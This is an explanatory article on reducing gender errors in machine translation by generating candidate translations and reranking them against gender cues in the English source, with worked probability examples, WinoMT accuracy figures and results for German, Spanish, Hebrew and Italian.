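# Repairing gender errors in machine translation by reranking candidates against the source sentence

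## Gender errors in translation and the idea of choosing among candidates

Machine translation systems often give a person the wrong grammatical gender when they translate from English into a language such as German, Spanish, Hebrew or Hindi. They can translate a female doctor as male or a male nurse as female, even when the English sentence makes the gender clear. Most early attempts to fix this changed the system, by retraining it or by training it further on more balanced text. Reranking leaves the system unchanged. The system produces several translations of a sentence, a separate program checks each one against the English, and the user gets one whose gender agrees with the English.

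### What goes wrong

Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, give the example "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy." A human translator would take "she" to be the doctor and write "die Ärztin", the German for a female doctor. A system that learned from text in which most doctors are men may write "der Arzt", a male doctor. (Grammar alone would let "she" be the nurse, so even this simple case takes some interpretation.)

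Gender errors arise because languages mark gender differently. English marks it mainly on pronouns, and "doctor" can refer to a man or a woman. German has no such neutral option in ordinary use, and both the article and the noun change with gender. Spanish has "el médico" and "la médica", and in Hebrew and Hindi many verb forms change too. The translator therefore has to add information that the English noun lacks, using the rest of the sentence. A word that supplies this information, such as "she", is a source cue.

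Most systems produce a translation from left to right, so one wrong choice can lead to another. Saunders and Byrne's English–German system translated a sentence about a cleaner who hates the developer "because she always leaves the room dirty". It made the developer masculine, "den Entwickler", and then translated "she" as "er" ("he"), which removed the cue to the developer's gender from the German.

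When the source does contain a cue, a translation can preserve it, so that readers can tell the person's gender, or contradict it, as "der Arzt" does. It can also erase the cue, in which case the sentence is grammatical and contains no mistaken form but doesn't show whether the person is a man or a woman. Savi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation*, use this three-way division because Hindi grammar often hides the subject's gender in sentences like "She completed the project".

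"The doctor had been busy" contains no cue to the doctor's gender, so the masculine and feminine German translations are both correct as far as anyone can tell from the sentence. *FairQE* (2026), a study of gender bias in automatic quality scoring, makes a similar distinction. It counts pronouns, kinship words such as "mother" and gendered titles among the explicit cues, and treats neutral job names and names of unknown gender as ambiguous.

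Systems also show a bias when the source sentence leaves gender ambiguous. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, translated 1,827 sentences from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into Spanish and French. Every system they tested leaned towards masculine job names, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google Translate. The most lopsided case was "housekeeper", a job in which 96.5% of workers in the Basque Country are women. Checking agreement with the source cannot correct this bias, so the repair described here applies only to sentences whose source makes gender explicit.

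A gender error most obviously harms the person whom the translation misgenders. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) point out in *First the Worst* that it can also harm the speaker, who may seem to hold views they do not hold if the translation uses stereotyped genders. More widely, if translations repeatedly turn female mechanics into men and male housekeepers into women, readers see a more stereotyped world than the original writers described.

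### How a translation system picks its words

A translation model writes a translation one word (or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it uses the source sentence and the translation so far to assign a probability to every possible next word. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its words. Since this product quickly becomes tiny, researchers usually work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a more probable translation.

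Suppose, in an invented example for the doctor sentence, that the model gives "Der" a probability of 0.7 as the first word and "Die" a probability of 0.2. Suppose also that "Arzt" follows "Der" with probability 0.9, as does "Ärztin" after "Die". The masculine opening then has probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, or a log-likelihood of about −0.46, and the feminine opening has 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, or about −1.71. The word "she" has some influence on these probabilities, but the training text in which doctors were men has more.

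The translation a user sees depends on how the system turns probabilities into a sentence, usually by beam search. With a beam of four, the system extends its partial translations at each step and keeps the four most probable results. It ends with a short list of complete translations, called an n-best list, and outputs the top one. If the rest of the sentence is equally probable either way, beam search will output "der Arzt" every time, even though the model assigned the feminine version a probability of nearly one in five.

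A system that uses sampling instead draws each word at random according to its probability. With the same numbers, about 18 translations in 100 would begin with "Die Ärztin", and ten independent draws would include at least one of them about 86% of the time. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne cite a finding by Roberts and colleagues that beam search amplifies gender bias compared with sampling. The arithmetic shows why, since beam search consistently picks the more probable gender, while sampling sometimes picks the other.

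Both methods can supply a candidate pool, a set of alternative translations of one source sentence. The correct translation is often in the pool but ranked below the one the system would normally output, and reranking is a way to find it.

### The repair in four steps

1. **Find the cue.** A program identifies "she" and works out that it refers to the doctor, a task known as coreference resolution. The doctor's gender in the translation should be feminine.
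2. **Generate candidates.** The translation system produces a pool, for example the 4 or 20 best results of a beam search.
3. **Score agreement.** For each candidate, a word-alignment tool finds the German word or words that translate "doctor". A second tool reads their grammatical gender from their form. "Die Ärztin" agrees with the cue and "der Arzt" does not.
4. **Choose.** The program keeps the candidates that agree best and outputs the most probable or the best of them.

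This is close to the procedure of Saunders and colleagues, who give a candidate one point for each aligned word of the right gender and break ties by log-likelihood. When the doctor is a woman, a very probable "der Arzt" therefore cannot outrank an improbable "die Ärztin". Savi and colleagues are less strict in one of their two methods, which adds a gender score and a quality score, with more weight on gender, and subtracts a penalty for constructions that tend to erase gender.

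The procedure can correct a gender error only if at least one candidate agrees with the cue. Otherwise, all candidates score zero, the tie-break picks the most probable one, and the user gets the same wrong translation as before. A mistake in the first step does more damage, because the program then looks for the wrong gender and may replace a correct translation with an incorrect one.

Repairs of this kind are "post-hoc", meaning that they change the output of a model that has already been trained. They don't change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so nobody has to collect new translations or retrain the model. But the model remains as biased as before, and the correction has to run again for every sentence.

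### How researchers measure the errors

The standard test is WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences built from templates. Each sentence mentions two people, usually by their jobs, and has a pronoun that refers to one of them. In most sentences the pronoun is a form of "he" or "she", which settles that person's gender. Masculine and feminine cases are balanced. WinoMT also has two subsets of 1,584 sentences each, one where the pronouns match the stereotype of the job according to US labour statistics, as with a female housekeeper, and one where they go against it.

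Gender accuracy is the share of test sentences in which the person's translated gender matches the cue. A program checks this without human review by aligning the English with the translation, finding the word for the person and analysing its gender, much as in the third step of the repair. Accuracy makes sense only where there is a right answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) reports separate figures for WinoMT's ambiguous sentences but warns against interpreting them, because a single correct label cannot describe how a model should translate such sentences.

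A single accuracy figure can hide a large gap between men and women, so many papers also report ΔG, the F1 score for masculine sentences minus the F1 score for feminine ones. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. For the masculine sentences, precision is the share of masculine translations that should have been masculine, and recall is the share of masculine sentences that were translated as masculine.

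A system that translates everyone as masculine scores 50% accuracy on a test that is half masculine and half feminine. Its masculine recall is 100% and its masculine precision is 50%, which gives a masculine F1 of about 67. Its feminine F1 is zero, so ΔG is about 67. The goal is a value near zero, and a large negative value would mean the system does worse on men.

Neither number measures whether a repair has damaged the rest of the translation. For that, researchers often use BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human reference translation. WinoMT has no reference translations, so they compute BLEU on a separate, general test set. BLEU also detects gender errors poorly, since changing "der Arzt" to "die Ärztin" alters just two words. A steady BLEU score suggests only that general quality has held up.

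The strictest of these measures is minimal pair accuracy, which Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) carry over from their earlier work in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*. It uses pairs of sentences that are identical except for the pronoun. In one pair, an analyst consults a librarian because "she" or "he" knows a lot about books. The model gets credit only if it writes "la bibliotecaria" for "she" and "il bibliotecario" for "he". A model that makes every librarian female would score 50% on ordinary accuracy for this pair and 0% on minimal pair accuracy. The measure therefore distinguishes a model that uses the pronoun from one that relies on stereotypes and is sometimes right by chance.

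### How often recent models err

Manna and colleagues used WinoMT to test English-to-Italian translation by three related models with 7 billion parameters each. Llama 2 is a general-purpose language model. TowerBase is Llama 2 with further training on multilingual text and translations, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase with instruction tuning on examples of translation tasks. The researchers compared these models with three older systems built only for translation or adapted to it.

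| Model | Overall accuracy | Masculine | Feminine | Minimal pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 48.9% | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% |
| OPUS-MT (older) | 42.6% | 70.1% | 20.6% | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 (older) | 57.0% | 79.6% | 41.8% | 30.2% |
| mBART (older) | 60.9% | 83.2% | 46.5% | 38.5% |

TowerInstruct is the best of the three newer models, but it gets the gender right for only about half of the women and fails on almost two thirds of minimal pairs. Perhaps more surprisingly, the older mBART does slightly better both overall and on minimal pairs. Better general translation does not seem to improve the handling of gender, since TowerBase translates better than Llama 2 but scores no higher on gender. Instruction tuning helped, although accuracy on masculine sentences fell.

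Stereotypes account for much of the pattern. TowerInstruct's accuracy was 75.9% where the pronoun matched the stereotype and 49.7% where it did not. TowerBase's accuracy was 8.4% for women in stereotypically male jobs. Llama 2 and TowerBase never produced the feminine "la meccanica" for a mechanic in the pairs they got right.

Manna and colleagues also replaced "he" and "she" with "they" to test the models without a gender cue. Where the program could detect a gender, TowerBase chose the masculine 85.6% of the time and TowerInstruct 75.2%. So a feminine pronoun has to override a strong masculine default. *ConGA* (2026), which compares gender in English sentences with gender in their Italian translations, also finds that Tower and mBART both produce too many masculine forms and too few feminine ones.

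These accuracy figures are probably somewhat too low. The program could not detect any gender in 9% to 13% of the translations, and it counted all of those as errors. For TowerInstruct the share was 12.8%, so if all of those translations had been right, its overall accuracy would be about 71%. The sentences with a neutral pronoun probably lower the overall figures too, since Italian has no widely used matching neutral form. Neither point explains the gap between men and women.

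A bigger caveat is that a 7-billion-parameter model is small by 2026 standards. Nobody appears to have published WinoMT results for the year's leading models, so it is unclear how often they contradict an explicit cue. The existing evidence consists of individual failures. In examples that Manna and colleagues collected in September 2025, ChatGPT translated a male housekeeper as "la governante" and a female farmer as "il contadino".

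*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 3,456 items that are hard to translate, contains a more recent case. One English sentence reads, "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google Translate all used "sestry", a feminine word for nurses, in Czech. The word "men's" shows that the nurses are men, but no pronoun indicates their gender. The example shows that strong models still make such errors, but the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often, because contributors could submit only examples that most of the available models had failed.

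In the same benchmark, Zouhar and colleagues attach rules to each example, such as an instruction that the word for "nurse" must not be feminine. Language models passed 7.2% of the examples on average when they translated without seeing the rules, and 89.8% when they saw them. When they had to write the rules themselves, they passed only 12.9%. These results hint that the difficulty lies in working out what to look out for, since the models could usually produce an acceptable translation once they had been told. However, some rules more or less give the answer away, and most of the examples have nothing to do with gender.

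## Finding the gender evidence in the source sentence

Before a program can check a translation, it needs a record of what the English establishes about each person. For the busy doctor, the record has one entry: doctor, feminine. The translation model cannot be trusted to supply it, because it often ignores the pronoun. A separate tool therefore reads the English and builds the record:

1. Find the words that carry gender, such as "she", "mother" or "Mr".
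2. Link each of these words to the person it refers to (coreference resolution).
3. Record for each person whether the translation must be masculine, must be feminine or has no requirement.
4. If nothing settles anyone's gender, leave the system's usual translation in place.

Researchers distinguish two sources of gender evidence. An oracle cue comes from outside the program and is treated as correct, such as a label in a test set or a gender the user has stated. An inferred cue is one the program works out itself. Experiments with oracle cues measure what reranking could achieve with perfect evidence, while those with inferred cues measure what it achieves in practice. Saunders and colleagues tested both and found that, with their best candidate pools, accuracy was only two to three points lower with inferred cues.

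### Which words count as evidence

*FairQE* sorts the expressions that a detector may meet into twelve categories, six explicit and six ambiguous.

| Explicit | Ambiguous |
|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns ("she", "his") | Neutral job and role nouns ("doctor") |
| Kinship nouns ("mother", "uncle") | Neutral pronouns (singular "they", "someone") |
| Gendered noun pairs ("actor", "actress") | Names of unknown gender ("Alex", "Sam") |
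| Titles ("Mr", "Mrs") | Missing subjects ("Arrived early") |
| Forms that mark the speaker's gender, as in Japanese | Neutral relation nouns ("colleague", "partner") |
| Grammatical agreement, as in Romance languages | Groups and generic references ("people") |

Only the first four explicit categories matter much when the source is English. Kinship nouns and titles are the most dependable, because they usually appear right next to the mention of the person they describe. "Actor" is weaker evidence than "actress", since many women call themselves actors.

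Pronouns are harder to use because they can refer to someone mentioned further away in the text. "She is an engineer" leaves little doubt that the engineer is a woman. "The nurse finished his work" is less certain. Saunders and Olsen (2023) point out in *Gender, names and other mysteries* that it could follow "The technician left early", in which case "his" might refer to the technician. Most translation systems work on one sentence at a time, so they cannot rule this out. Assuming the nurse is male is still reasonable when the sentence mentions nobody else.

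The pronoun may also be in a later sentence than the noun. Savi and colleagues include 2,250 cases like "The engineer completed the project. Later, she received an award." A system that translates each sentence separately will translate "engineer" before it processes "she". The cue finder therefore needs both sentences as input, even if the translation model does not.

Saunders and Olsen found gendered pronouns ("he", "she" and related forms) in only 11% to 15% of English lines from film subtitles and under 4% of lines from European Parliament debates. Personal names were more common in both, which makes them an appealing source of evidence too.

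### Names, and knowledge about a particular person

A name can help the reranker when the person's gender is known from outside the sentence. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a news sentence reporting that a candidate called Vallejo had narrowly "edged out Calderon, who had led polls before election day". In German, "who" must be translated here as either the masculine "der" or the feminine "die". The translation system gave the version with "der" a log-likelihood of −12.3, higher than the −14.6 for the same sentence with "die". Nothing in the sentence gives Calderon's gender, but earlier sentences in the article showed that the feminine was right. Once the researchers entered that fact, the reranker chose "die".

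This evidence is sound because it concerns this particular Calderon. A database of politicians or the user could also have supplied it. A general list that maps names to genders would not have shown Calderon's gender reliably, because only the surname was available to look up, and men and women share surnames.

First names are better evidence but still unreliable. Saunders and Olsen note that Andrea is a man's name in some cultures and a woman's in others, that James is also a surname, and that some people choose a name that does not match the gender others expect. Even a full name can be ambiguous, since the actor Taylor Lautner and his wife now have the same one.

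Name-to-gender tools inherit these problems. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) compares one such tool, genderComputer, with human judgements and finds it reliable overall, but with an F1 score of only about 50% on names that people assigned to neither gender. *For the Misgendered Chinese in Gender Bias Research* (2024) reports that three commercial tools do poorly on Chinese names in Pinyin, the Latin-alphabet spelling. Pinyin omits the characters, whose meanings suggest a gender.

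Even if a system guesses the gender of a name correctly, it may apply that gender to words that refer to someone else. In "That was your father, Finn", Finn could be the father or the person listening. Saunders and Olsen had annotators check translated lines that contained a name but no gendered pronoun. The gendered words in the translation plausibly referred to the named person in fewer than a third of these lines.

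Savi and colleagues therefore do not repair 7,410 sentences whose only gender cue is an Indian name. Under the similar annotation guidelines in *ConGA*, annotators mark names as ambiguous, except for the full name of a well-known public figure whose gender they can verify. Among sentence pairs with a likely name in the English and gendered words in the translation, over 80% had no gendered English pronoun, so a reranker that treats names as ambiguous would often have no evidence to use unless earlier text or the user supplied the gender.

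### Linking the pronoun to the right person

A gendered pronoun is easy to find in the source sentence, but deciding who it refers to can require knowledge of the world. In the WinoMT sentence "The broker called the client because she had new stocks to recommend," the grammar allows "she" to be either person. Brokers recommend stocks to clients, so "she" is almost certainly the broker.

Saunders and colleagues list German candidates for this sentence from two searches. Three of the candidates show how important the link is, and all three end with "weil sie neue Aktien zu empfehlen hatte" ("because she had new stocks to recommend").

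| Candidate | Broker | Client | Agrees if "she" is the broker | Agrees if "she" is the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Der Makler rief den Kunden an | masculine | masculine | no | no |
| Die Maklerin rief den Kunden an | feminine | masculine | yes | no |
| Der Makler rief die Klientin an | masculine | feminine | no | yes |

The first candidate is the system's normal output, and it gets the broker's gender wrong. With the right link, a reranker choosing from all three candidates picks "Die Maklerin" and repairs the error. With the wrong link, it picks "die Klientin", so the broker is still a man and the client is now a woman, which the English never states. This also changes the meaning, because "sie" now matches the client and the sentence reads as if the client had stocks to recommend. In the normal output, "sie" matches neither noun, so a German reader can at least see that something is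 wrong.

The linking tool in these experiments was RoBERTa, a language model that its developers had tuned on Winograd sentences, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, found that its labels matched human ones on 84% of WinoMT sentences. It did equally well for men and women, and for stereotypical and anti-stereotypical jobs. But each WinoMT sentence has only one pronoun, and the researchers warn that the tool might do worse on sentences with several. *WinoPron* (2024), a test of coreference systems, also shows lower accuracy on object forms such as "him" than on other pronoun forms.

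General-purpose language models can also do the linking, but they may have their own gender bias. Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Correct-Detect*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 who a pronoun referred to in sentences where most people favour one answer. GPT-4o chose that answer with full confidence in 52% of sentences about men and 35% of sentences about women. Llama's figures were 48% and 29%, while human annotators were nearly even at 53% and 49%. A cue finder with this bias would fail more often on sentences about women, as the translation model already does. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones need to be tested.

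### Choosing a tool

Keyword and pattern rules require the least computation, and their results are predictable. Saunders and Olsen counted gendered pronouns in millions of lines by searching for only eight pronoun forms. Rules work well for "Mrs" or for a lone pronoun in a sentence about one person, but they cannot determine whether a pronoun refers to the broker or the client. RoBERTa can attempt this, but another program must first pick out the pronoun.

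A language model given a list of cue types can detect more kinds of evidence. In *FairQE*, GPT-4.1-mini receives the twelve categories, the English sentence and its translation. It is instructed to judge from the English alone whether gender is explicit, and to use the translation only to match words. On English–German data, it labelled 91.1% of 1,200 explicit sentences as explicit. It did much worse on 1,503 ambiguous sentences, labelling 67.0% as ambiguous and 21.6% as explicit.

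False cues are more serious than missed cues for reranking, because they make the program impose a gender that the source does not support. A missed cue leaves the usual translation in place. The false cues did little harm to *FairQE*'s quality scores, but a reranker has less protection because it acts on its cues directly.

The English phrase "all those adventurers" doesn't specify gender. In the same study, the detector reported a gender cue in the phrase when given the feminine Spanish translation ("aventureras"), but not when given the masculine one ("aventureros"). The translation had influenced a judgement that should have depended only on the English. A reranker can avoid this by giving the detector only the source sentence. It also has to establish which person each cue describes, because *FairQE*'s detector matches source words to target words without identifying the person.

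It probably makes sense to use rules for titles, kinship nouns and sentences about one person, and a coreference tool only when a pronoun could refer to more than one person.

### When to leave the sentence alone

The program should not rerank for a person whose gender the source sentence does not indicate, because there is no correct gender to select. Such cases are common. In the English sentences of *ConGA*, 909 of 1,559 gender tags (58%) are "ambiguous", including the tags for every "I" and "you" whose gender the sentence does not indicate.

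Language models are poor at detecting when a pronoun is ambiguous and they should abstain. In "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", "he" clearly refers to Matthew, but in "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon", "she" could refer to either woman. Shore and colleagues found that people were much less consistent on ambiguous sentences like the second, while the models' consistency barely changed. They conclude that the models can either resolve pronouns or detect ambiguity, depending on the prompt, but not both at once.

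Asking the same question several times and abstaining when the answers differ would not help much either, because GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs for 43% of the clear sentences and 40% of the ambiguous ones. It might work better to use one prompt to check whether the sentence makes clear who the pronoun refers to and a separate prompt to identify that person, but this has not been tested for translation.

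Abstaining also has a drawback, because the usual translation is often masculine by default. Saunders and Olsen suggest showing the user several versions or letting the user set the gender. The user's choice then serves as an oracle cue for reranking.

### Several people, groups and singular "they"

A single gender label for a whole sentence is not enough. In the invented example "The lawyer called her brother, a nurse," the lawyer must be feminine and the nurse masculine, so a candidate that makes both feminine is wrong. *ConGA* handles this by adding a number to each tag, and would tag the lawyer F1 and the nurse M2.

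In 2020, Saunders and colleagues showed what can happen without this separation. They fine-tuned translation models on sentences about one person, then tested them on WinoMT, whose sentences mention two people but indicate the gender of only one. After fine-tuning, the other person's gender matched the pronoun about 27 percentage points more often in German and 30 points more often in Spanish. The models had learned to apply "she" to everyone in the sentence. WinoMT accuracy doesn't detect this error because it measures only the gender of the person the pronoun refers to.

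Plural pronouns can also carry gender. One *ConGA* sentence begins "Many of the women working with me had to leave once they got married". *ConGA* tags "they" as feminine because it refers to the women, and "me" as ambiguous. The sentence later says that the husbands would not let "them" work, and both Italian systems in the study translated that "them" with the masculine "li". A cue finder that treats every "they" or "them" as neutral would miss the error. The tags are a useful guide to hard cases, but they come from one trained linguist, so it is unclear how often other annotators would agree.

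"They" can also refer to one person, either because the writer does not know the person's gender or because the person is non-binary. The program first has to distinguish this use from the plural. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) had more than 40 language-model set-ups label 174 uses of "they" from Reddit as plural, generic ("any expert worth their salt") or specific to one person. The best model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5%, compared with 86.2% for a human majority vote. It did worst on "they" for one specific person, the category that matters most here.

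Even when the label is correct, singular "they" supports neither the masculine nor the feminine form. If the program abstains, a non-binary person will usually get the masculine default. For 1,826 WinoMT sentences with "they", Saunders and colleagues added one version to each list of German candidates that had placeholders instead of the gendered article and noun ending. A user could later replace the placeholders with preferred forms. The reranker picked that version 92% of the time. However, the researchers had to write the neutral candidates themselves, so the result shows only that reranking can select such a translation if a system can produce one.

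## Producing candidates that include the right gender

A reranker can output "die Ärztin" only if at least one candidate contains it. That depends on how the system generates candidates and how many it generates. Generating a large number is slow, and takes far longer than choosing among them. In *Quit While You're Ahead*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) timed systems that produced 512 candidates for each piece of text. Generation took 53.5 seconds on average, and choosing took 1.4.

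### Why beam search rarely changes the gender

An ordinary beam search already produces an n-best list of candidates to rerank, but they tend to differ in wording rather than in gender.

Saunders and colleagues list four German candidates for each of five randomly chosen WinoMT sentences. In one sentence, an assistant hires a driver who "offered an excellent service". Three candidates differ only in the German word for "excellent", and the fourth has a different word for "as". Both people are masculine in all four. The candidates for a sentence about a broker with stocks to recommend vary a little more. They include two masculine words for "client", one candidate with a female client and one with "er" ("he") in place of "sie" ("she"), but none has a female broker.

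The invented doctor example shows how this can happen. Its feminine opening was 0.29 times as probable as the masculine one (0.18 against 0.63). Suppose the rest of the sentence contains three words that each have a synonym 0.7 times as probable as the first choice. Replacing one, two or all three of them multiplies the probability of the translation by 0.7, 0.49 or 0.34. Counting the original, there are eight masculine versions, and even the least probable is more probable than the best feminine version (0.34 against 0.29). The feminine version therefore ranks ninth, and a beam of four or eight would not include it. With a fourth such word, it would rank sixteenth.

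Sampling avoids this problem, because synonyms later in the sentence do not affect how often a sample begins with "Die Ärztin".

### What sampling changes

The best-known evidence that beam search worsens gender bias comes from Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*. They translated German news into English and measured recall, the share of pronouns in the human translation that the system also produced. Recall of "she" was 0.35 with sampling and 0.04 with beam search, and recall of "her" was 0.33 with sampling and 0.02 with beam search. Recall of male pronouns was higher with beam search than with sampling, and beam search never replaced a male pronoun with a female one.

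With full training, beam search scored about 14 BLEU points higher than sampling. To compare the two methods at equal quality, the researchers trained the beam-search model for only a third of an epoch (a third of one pass through the training data), which brought both systems to a BLEU score of 16.2. A model with so little training may handle pronouns badly for other reasons, so the gap in these figures reflects both the search method and the lack of training, and the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

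Roberts and colleagues also compared the two methods on fully trained models. From English into German, beam search increased the share of feminine pronouns. German "sie" is more common than "er" because it can mean "she", "they" or "you". Beam search therefore favours the more common form, which is usually but not always masculine.

Luo, Cherry and Foster (2024), in *To Diverge or Not to Diverge*, compared beam search and sampling more cleanly by using both on the same models, translating from English into French, German and Chinese. They studied sentence structure rather than gender. Beam search kept the English structure more often than sampling in all three languages, and the difference was largest where the sampled translations kept it about 40% to 50% of the time. If gender behaves similarly, beam search leaves out alternatives most often where the model gives the options nearly equal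 probability, and a few samples should be enough to recover those alternatives.

The variety of sampled candidates depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before each draw. At temperature T, the system raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose "Der" has a probability of 0.7, "Die" 0.2 and one other word 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, but a temperature of 0.5 lowers the probability of "Die" to 0.07. Translation systems often use a low temperature to avoid mistakes, which also removes many feminine candidates. *ConGA* also used a low temperature and leaves open whether a higher one would weaken the masculine default.

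Sampling is often more practical than beam search with large language models. *The power of Prompts* (2024), a study of gender bias in translation by such models, avoids beam search because of the time and computing resources it would need.

### How many samples it takes

Let p be the chance that one sample has the right gender. If the samples are independent, all k of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that the pool contains at least one correct candidate, its coverage, is

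coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent sample has probability p = 0.2 of having the right gender, the chance that at least one does is 67% with five samples and 99% with twenty. With p = 0.02, the chances are only 10% and 33%. Reaching 95% takes 14 samples when p = 0.2 and 149 when p = 0.02.

The formula holds for a single sentence, and using it with an average p for a whole test set can be very misleading. In all three of these invented test sets, the average p is 0.2:

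| Test set | 1 sample | 5 samples | 20 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sentence has p = 0.2 | 20% | 67% | 99% | 100% |
| Half have p = 0.38, half have p = 0.02 | 20% | 50% | 67% | 93% |
| A fifth have p = 1, the rest have p = 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, the model always gets a fifth of the sentences right and never gets the others right, so extra samples don't help. All three cases score 20% with one translation per sentence, so that score can't distinguish them. To find out which case applies, a developer has to draw perhaps 20 samples for each test sentence and check how p varies between sentences.

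The value of p seems to vary a lot. When the English contained no gender cue, the models in *The power of Prompts* chose feminine words in roughly 6% to 25% of cases, mainly for jobs that people associate with women. TowerBase gave the correct gender for only 8.4% of women in stereotypically male jobs. Both results come from one translation per sentence, so they do not measure p directly, but they suggest that sampling helps least with the people whom translations misgender most often, such as female mechanics.

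*Reranking Laws for Language Generation* (Farinhas, Li and Martins, 2024) develops a general theory of this problem. If each of N independent candidates has probability ε of being unacceptable and the reranker never errs, the system fails with probability ε^N. This is one minus the coverage, with ε = 1 − p.

For the more realistic case of dependent candidates, they let the failure chance vary according to a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. The probability that all N candidates fail is the product of (α + i − 1) / (α + β + i − 1) for i = 1 to N. For large N, this shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−β), much more slowly than ε^N. If α approaches zero while the average failure rate stays the same, the candidates for a sentence become either all acceptable or all unacceptable. The last row of the table shows this case,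 in which the researchers call reranking "hopeless".

They tested the theory on COVID-19 medical text that the language model TowerInstruct 13B translated from English into Portuguese, Spanish and Russian, with 50 samples per sentence. A translation counted as unacceptable if its automatic quality score was below 0.85. The best fit was α = 0.1 and β = 0.46. With these values, a single translation fails 18% of the time, every candidate in a pool of five fails 8% of the time, and every candidate in a pool of fifty fails about 3% of the time. If candidates failed independently at the same average rate, all five would fail only 0.02% of the time. The test measured general quality, and the parameters for gender errors could be better or worse.

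The theory also covers rerankers that make mistakes. Under one standard model of ranking errors, the failure rate for independent candidates still falls exponentially as the pool grows, but more slowly. A reranker that is only slightly better than chance doesn't guarantee that the failure rate will keep falling. Farinhas and colleagues give an example in which it falls from ε to about ε² and stays there however many candidates the system generates.

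A larger pool also does not help when the program misinterprets a gender cue in the source. If it wrongly labels the broker as a man, extra candidates only make it more likely to find a translation with a male broker.

### Searching only for changes of gender

Gender-constrained search avoids the competition from synonyms by fixing the wording and letting only the gender change. Saunders and colleagues illustrate it with the Spanish "el médico" ("the doctor", masculine):

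1. An ordinary beam search produces a first translation, "el médico".
2. A table of inflections supplies the gender alternatives for each word. "El" can stay or become "la", and "médico" can stay or become "médica".
3. The program combines these alternatives into a lattice, a small network in which every path from start to finish is one version of the translation. Two choices for each of two words give four paths: "el médico", "el médica", "la médico" and "la médica".
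4. The translation model runs a second beam search on the same English sentence, but this time it can only follow paths in the lattice. It gives each version a probability.
5. The most probable versions become the candidate pool.

"El médica" and "la médico" are ungrammatical, so a good model should give them low probabilities. That leaves only "el médico" and "la médica" as likely candidates, so even a small beam should include "la médica".

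Saunders and Byrne introduced this kind of search in 2020, but they used a separate model with extra gender training for the second pass. The later version uses the original model for both passes. It still takes two searches per sentence, although the second could reuse some of the computation from the first. It also requires an inflection table for each target language. The researchers built these tables from large vocabulary lists, using existing grammar tools for German and Spanish and fixed rules for Hebrew. The method works only if the developer can control the model's search, which commercial translation services usually don't allow.

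For the broker sentence, the constrained search puts "Die Maklerin", the female broker, in third place, and the reranker can select it. The method fails on another of the five printed examples, "The teacher explained the situation to the chief and felt understood by her." The four candidates vary the gender of the teacher and of the pronoun, but the chief is masculine in all of them. With two options for each of n words, a lattice has 2^n paths, so a beam of four can easily miss the one with the right genders. Some places also go to ungrammatical candidates. For a sentence about a labourer who wants a job, the search changed the article of "Job", a masculine noun in German, and produced "die Job".

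A bigger limitation is that the search can only change the inflection of words in the first translation. This doesn't help when the sentence structure hides the person's gender, as it often does in Hindi. The pool then has to include a translation with a different construction or an extra word such as "woman".

### The English-to-German, Spanish and Hebrew experiment

Saunders and colleagues tested ordinary and constrained search, each with and without reranking. They trained a six-layer Transformer (the standard type of neural network for translation) for each language pair. They trained the German model on news and web text, the Spanish one on United Nations documents, and the Hebrew one on a much smaller collection of transcribed talks. To compensate for the smaller dataset, they started training the Hebrew model from the finished German one.

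The table gives their gender accuracy on WinoMT.

| Beam | Constrained search | Reranking | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | no | no | 60.1% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| 4 | yes | no | 59.1% | 48.3% | 47.4% |
| 4 | no | oracle cues | 66.5% | 53.9% | 52.0% |
| 4 | yes | oracle cues | 77.9% | 55.7% | 54.5% |
| 20 | no | no | 59.0% | 46.4% | 46.8% |
| 20 | no | oracle cues | 74.3% | 63.5% | 59.3% |
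| 20 | yes | oracle cues | 84.2% | 66.3% | 65.3% |
| 20 | yes | inferred cues | 81.8% | 63.5% | 62.8% |

Constrained search has almost no effect without reranking. It adds candidates of the other gender, but the system still outputs the most probable candidate, which tends to have the same gender as before.

Reranking an ordinary list of four candidates raises accuracy by about 5 to 6 points. Reranking a list of twenty raises it by 12 to 17 points over the same beam without reranking. Many of the correct translations must therefore have ranked between fifth and twentieth, like the ninth-placed doctor in the invented example.

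Constrained search helped German most. With a beam of four, it added 11 points over reranking alone, compared with about 2 in Spanish and Hebrew. In those two languages a wider beam helped more, and reranking twenty ordinary candidates worked better than reranking four constrained ones. The study does not explain the difference, so developers working on a new language would have to try both methods.

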